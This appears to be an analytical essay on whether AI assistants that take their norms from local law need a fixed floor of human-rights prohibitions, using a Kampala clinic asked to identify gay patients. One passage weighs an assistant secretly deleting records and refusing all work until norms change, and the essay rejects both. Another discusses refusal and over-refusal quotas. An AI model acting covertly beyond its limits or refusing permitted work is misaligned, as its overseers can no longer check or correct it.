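An assistant can identify the right country, apply its law correctly and still help to persecute someone. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 punishes sex between people of the same sex with life imprisonment. Mauritania's penal code punishes renouncing Islam with death. Suppose a clinic in Kampala uses an AI assistant that takes its norms from Ugandan law. The police want the names of male patients who have mentioned a boyfriend, and the manager tells the assistant to search the records. If local law allows the request, swapping in the local corpus gives the assistant no reason to refuse.

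Kolt and colleagues think a well-aligned system would clearly not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about other laws, such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it. They also think that letting a system choose which laws to follow would risk unequal treatment and could in time erode the rule of law. Prosecutors and judges make similar choices when they drop charges or strike down statutes, but they have legal authority to do so, which an AI company lacks.

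The danger is smaller if the exceptions form a short public list that applies to everyone. A clinic can then find out in advance what the assistant will refuse to do, and the assistant doesn't decide case by case which statutes to obey. Such a list is a fixed floor, a set of norms that stays in force whichever local corpus the system uses. The main proposals would take these norms from human rights.

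### What human rights would fix

Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, propose human rights as a basis for AI values across cultures and as a check on national laws that leave some groups unprotected. They point out that AI fairness research has drawn largely on American civil rights law, so it has studied discrimination by race and gender closely but has rarely dealt with religion or language. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, covers all four. Prabhakaran and colleagues don't think rights cover all of ethics, only some especially important claims.

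Some rights would work poorly as a fixed minimum because what they require depends on the country. The right to health, for instance, is a right to the highest attainable standard of health, which is lower in a poor country than in a rich one. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that this standard could rise if AI makes care cheaper.

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, avoid this problem by including only negative rights, which protect people from interference. They would start with the most widely supported ones, including the rights to life, personal security and property and the right not to be tortured. Positive rights, which entitle people to something such as education or a pension, would remain mainly the state's responsibility. Fixing only negative rights leaves a lot to local law. For example, an assistant that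 ignored a stranger collapsing in a Berlin street would not breach any negative right, although German law requires people to help.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) describes agents that obey their users unless an instruction would breach a designated treaty. Governments would use these agents to show one another that they will keep their promises. One advantage over other proposals is that the state has agreed to the norms that bind its agents. But the paper covers only agents that states deploy, concentrates on new treaties about AI, and leaves human rights treaties to later work. A government that planned to persecute a minority could also decline to designate a treaty that forbids such persecution.

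### When rights conflict

Freedom from torture is one of the few rights that courts never weigh against other rights or interests. Governments may restrict most other rights for a good enough reason. Bajgar and Horenovsky describe a three-step analysis in which a court identifies the relevant rights, asks whether the conduct interferes with them, and decides whether the law permits the interference. At the last step, the court often applies a proportionality test, which weighs the right against a competing right or public interest. Under this test, free speech may outweigh privacy in one case but not in another.

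An AI system would have to predict the result before acting. Bajgar and Horenovsky count conduct as compatible with human rights if a designated system of courts or commissions would judge it so. They would train AI systems to predict those judgments from case law, statutes and human feedback. Since nearly every action carries some risk, a system that accepted none could do nothing, so they give each violation a large but finite penalty. Let *R* be the most reward the system can earn from its task, and *p* the probability of a violation at which it should hold back. The penalty is then *R*/*p*. A plan that earns the full reward but has a probability *q* of violating a right is worth

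*R* − *q*(*R*/*p*) = *R*(1 − *q*/*p*),

which is zero or less whenever *q* is at least *p*. If *R* is 100 and *p* is one in a thousand, the penalty is 100,000. A plan with a one in 500 chance of a violation is worth −100, so the system does better by doing nothing. A plan with a one in 10,000 chance is still worth 90, and the system goes ahead.

The formula handles physical risk better than moral disagreement. A robot can estimate how likely it is to hit someone, but in a dispute over rights the uncertainty may be about which judges will hear the case. Bajgar and Horenovsky would let the AI be cautious by avoiding anything that any court or commission in the legal system might condemn. That works if inaction is safe. But when a patient threatens to kill someone, warning the victim may violate the patient's privacy, and staying silent may lead to the victim's death. A floor of negative rights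 would favour silence, because the assistant itself would not be harming the victim. This is closer to the French rule than to California's, so even a minimal floor can favour one country's law over another's.

They also want legitimate public authorities, not the AI system, to decide when a public interest outweighs a right. In Kampala, the public authority is asking for the names, so the assistant could refuse only if someone had already decided that this authority's judgment doesn't count.

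### Who wrote the rights?

Critics object that human rights documents reflect unequal power. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, it had fewer than 60 members, and most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule. Some of the governments that voted for the declaration were denying those rights to their own colonial subjects. Western governments have since pressed their enemies on human rights harder than they have pressed their allies. If American companies now built the same rights into products that poorer countries can't easily replace, those countries would have even less chance to object.

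Prabhakaran and colleagues accept much of this history but reply that the drafting committee included members from China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union, and that many newly independent countries influenced the two human rights covenants of 1966. Anti-colonial movements also used human rights against Western powers. A norm with a bad history can still be a good one, and Germany's duty to rescue is an example. People who suffer persecution also often appeal to human rights themselves.

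This is a good answer to the charge that the rights are merely Western. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about power, because someone has to decide whether a particular request in Kampala violates those rights. If a company in San Francisco decides, Ugandans have no more say than they had in the company's original specification.

### Rights that governments read differently

Rights documents are also too general to decide many cases. Bajgar and Horenovsky quote the political theorist Richard Bellamy's observation that charters use abstract wording to win agreement and leave the disagreements for later. Even racial discrimination, the example Kolt and colleagues give, has hard cases. India's constitution lets the state reserve university places for disadvantaged castes, whereas the US Supreme Court ruled in 2023 against universities that considered applicants' race to increase diversity.

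How far international human rights agreements protect apostasy and homosexuality depends heavily on interpretation. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes the freedom to change one's religion, and Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote partly for that reason. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) instead protects the freedom "to have or to adopt" a religion, wording that drew less opposition. Neither document mentions sexual orientation. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), the UN committee that monitors the covenant found that Tasmania's ban on sex between men violated the right to privacy. Uganda joined the covenant a year later and still passed its Anti-Homosexuality Act in 2023.

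This is a serious problem for a floor based on consensus. If the floor contains only what nearly all governments accept, it will forbid slavery and torture but may not protect the patients in Kampala. If it follows the committee's reading, it will protect them, but Uganda's government can truthfully say it never agreed to that reading. Supporters would then have to argue that the committee is right, or that Uganda accepted the committee's role when it joined the covenant. The second argument is more consistent with the limits of a country's authority, because Uganda's own decision brought the norm into force there. But it doesn't apply to states that never joined, such as Saudi Arabia.

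### Agreement without shared reasons

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in the 1990s that people could agree on human rights norms without agreeing on why those norms are right. A Thai Buddhist might oppose torture because of a commitment to non-violence, and a Western liberal because of a commitment to individual dignity. This is a version of the overlapping consensus that Gabriel discusses, and Bajgar and Horenovsky also rely on it.

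Agreement on a norm's wording works well for the cases people had in mind when they agreed, but their reasons matter when a new case comes up. Suppose one doctor values truthfulness because it protects the patient's independence, and another because it keeps trust within the family. Both will condemn lying to a patient for money, but they may disagree when a patient's wife asks them not to tell him he has cancer. AI systems constantly meet cases that nobody discussed beforehand, so they can't rely on agreement about the wording alone.

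Taylor's argument therefore supports specific prohibitions better than broad principles. "Do not help to identify people for punishment because of their religion" leaves less room for disagreement than "respect human dignity". But specific rules leave gaps. Bajgar and Horenovsky prefer general rights because of the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which a system barred from its best plan looks for the closest one that the wording allows. For example, an assistant forbidden to list apostates might list everyone who has stopped attending a mosque. A developer could combine the two approaches by fixing specific prohibitions and adding examples of the evasions they are meant to cover.

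### UNESCO's rule on culture

In 2005, governments tried to limit how far culture may change shared norms in medicine when UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights. Under Article 12, people should give cultural diversity and pluralism "due regard" but must not use them to infringe human dignity, human rights or the declaration's other principles.

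This ranking settles some questions about the patient whose family wants the doctor to hide his cancer. Article 6 requires a patient's free and informed consent to treatment, so a doctor could hardly cite local custom to justify giving a competent man chemotherapy without telling him what it is for. The answer is less clear if there is no treatment to offer, because the declaration has no explicit right to hear a diagnosis. An English doctor could say that respect for autonomy requires her to tell him, and a Japanese doctor in 2002 could have said that it allowed her to speak to the family. Both could claim to be following the declaration, because Article 12 ranks culture below autonomy without defining what autonomy requires.

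The declaration isn't a binding treaty either. It is still useful for setting a floor because governments from every region accepted the ranking, which makes it harder for any of them to argue that custom excuses everything.

### What developers and governments allow people to change

Developers already set some fixed norms of their own. Kolt and colleagues note that Anthropic's revised constitution, published in January 2026, no longer includes the principles that the first version borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The constitution absolutely prohibits a short list of actions, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties or helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate power. The list doesn't specifically include persecuting a minority, so the model has to judge such cases by weighing values that include equal treatment, the protection of vulnerable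 groups and the rule of law. Conscience is also meant to be a safeguard if the law itself becomes morally catastrophic.

Anthropic lets operators, the companies that deploy Claude, restrict or adjust Claude's default behaviour but not turn it against users. Some protections for users depend on what is legal, however. For example, Claude must not help an operator illegally discriminate against users. Read literally, this rule does not cover discrimination in countries where it is lawful, although Claude could still refuse on other grounds.

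The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists persecution, genocide, torture and mass surveillance among the harms that OpenAI's models should never facilitate. In products such as ChatGPT, localisation may change only the lowest-ranking instructions, called guidelines, except to comply with the law. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes that local laws require, especially when they could affect fundamental rights.

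The exception matters because persecution is often legal where it happens. The ban on persecution has no exception of its own, so the assistant in Kampala should presumably refuse to search for gay patients. The right response is less clear if a government orders the company to remove health information for gay men, because the Model Spec also tells models to comply with applicable laws, and leaving out a paragraph may not look like persecution.

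China's government fixes some norms for generative AI by regulation. Its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power or damages national unity. They must also take steps against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and health. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers should keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and should show that it refuses at least 95% of those tested. To limit overcaution, the model may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions that it should answer.

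A hospital in Shanghai can't switch off China's AI rules, just as a hospital in Kampala can't switch off OpenAI's. The Chinese rules overlap with human rights norms on discrimination but conflict with them on political speech. A developer whose own fixed norms protect political speech can't fully follow both sets of rules, and may have to stay out of the Chinese market.

### Does the floor hold when the language changes?

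Writing a norm down doesn't ensure that a model treats it as fixed. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They varied the right, the severity and whether there was an emergency, and translated each scenario into seven other languages. Eleven models gave their opinion of the restriction, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse).

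Most models accepted the same restriction more readily in Chinese or Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, an old model, varied the most across languages, with an average of 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Models also accepted restrictions more readily during natural disasters, and when the restrictions limited economic, social and cultural rights rather than civil and political ones. Instructing a model in the system prompt to defend either government authority or individual rights changed its answers considerably.

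Human rights law permits many restrictions, so a high score isn't always a mistake. Machine translation may also have changed some scenarios. Two human raters gave the same score to only 56% of a sample of answers, though they were within one point on 95%. The models date from 2025 or earlier. But however the right to privacy is interpreted, it is no weaker in Hindi than in other languages. If switching languages can change a model's answers this much, a developer should test a floor in every language the product supports, and with system prompts written to override it.

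### Refusing, informing and imposing

The authority a developer needs to set a fixed norm depends on what the norm has the assistant do. If the assistant declines to search the clinic's records for gay patients, it takes no part in their arrest, but the police can still search the files themselves, and Uganda's law remains in force. The developer claims only the right to decide what its own product will help with.

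Doctors already refuse to take part in some practices, even when local authorities order them. The World Medical Association, an international federation of national medical associations, has told doctors since 1975 not to take part in torture, whatever the circumstances. In 2017 it called for an end to forced anal examinations, which police in some countries order as supposed proof of homosexual sex, though they have no scientific value. A doctor can refuse to perform one without claiming to set her country's laws. An AI system that took its norms from medical ethics would therefore already have some of the norms that should stay fixed across countries.

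An assistant can explain an unjust law without helping to enforce it. For example, a patient who asks whether he can safely mention his boyfriend needs to know the penalty and who may read his file. Explaining the statute to a police officer also usually does little harm, because he can read it himself. But if the assistant applies the statute to a particular man's messages for him, it is helping to enforce the law.

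An assistant would be imposing a foreign rule if it tried to make the clinic follow norms that Uganda hasn't adopted, for example by refusing all work until the clinic accepted American privacy rules, or by secretly deleting the records. Deleting them could save people from prison, and a nurse who did so might be a hero. But a system that secretly disobeys whenever it judges a law unjust is hard to check, and it will sometimes judge wrongly. If the assistant refuses openly, the manager can see what it won't do, and the assistant can still handle the clinic's appointments and prescriptions.

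An AI system's refusals come closer to imposing norms on a country as the system becomes harder to replace. When one doctor refuses to carry out a forced examination, the police can look for another. If a few foreign companies supply nearly every assistant in a country, their refusals could end the practice, and few people would regret that. But if the same companies also refused to help whenever a family asked for a diagnosis to be kept from the patient, Chinese doctors would in effect be working under a foreign code. Fixed norms that only bar assistants from taking part in grave wrongs are easier to defend than ones that settle ordinary disagreements in medical ethics.

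### Who could write and revise a floor?

AI developers currently write and revise the minimum norms for their own models. Governments have made one binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), a law journal article, explains that the treaty covers public authorities and private actors working for them. Members must assess and reduce risks from AI and provide remedies when it violates human rights. These duties apply to states and don't specify which requests a model should refuse. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) adds that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the treaty took on no obligation specific to general-purpose models.

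Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that states agree on a new convention, perhaps through the United Nations. National courts would do most of the enforcement, and an international agency with its own commissions would settle disputes and monitor risks. The agency would allow countries a "margin of appreciation", some freedom to apply a right in their own way. This margin would suit disagreements over how to tell a patient he is dying, but it would need limits, or Uganda could claim that its Act falls within it.

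Deciding which states should take part is harder. If every state does, governments that persecute minorities will help set the floor and will try to keep it low. If only like-minded states do, they can agree on more, but their floor will have less authority elsewhere. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that a smaller group could begin and others join later, as countries outside the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have done with its AI principles. States that came later wouldn't have helped write the text, but they could refuse it or ask for changes.

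Beltoft and colleagues recognise a related problem in their proposal for national AI constitutions, which is that the founding process needs authority before there is a constitution to confer it. They accept this as unavoidable and ask founders to be open about who is designing the process and by what mandate. The difficulty shows in their treatment of human rights, because they call a provision settled when deliberation has produced agreement, yet treat commitments grounded in those rights as settled from the start. That protects minorities from a hostile majority, but it also removes the most important provisions from the process that was supposed to make the document legitimate.

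A floor must also be open to revision. In 1948, sex between men was a crime in England and in every American state, so a floor written by consensus that year and then frozen would not have protected gay patients anywhere. One solution is to make it harder to remove a protection than to add one. But additions can override local norms too. Bajgar and Horenovsky mention that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a right to mental security, which would include a right not to be lied to by AI systems. If a convention added that right, no assistant could help a doctor give a cancer patient a false diagnosis, even in a country whose courts allow it. There are good arguments for such a rule, but countries still disagree about it, so adding it should require their agreement too.
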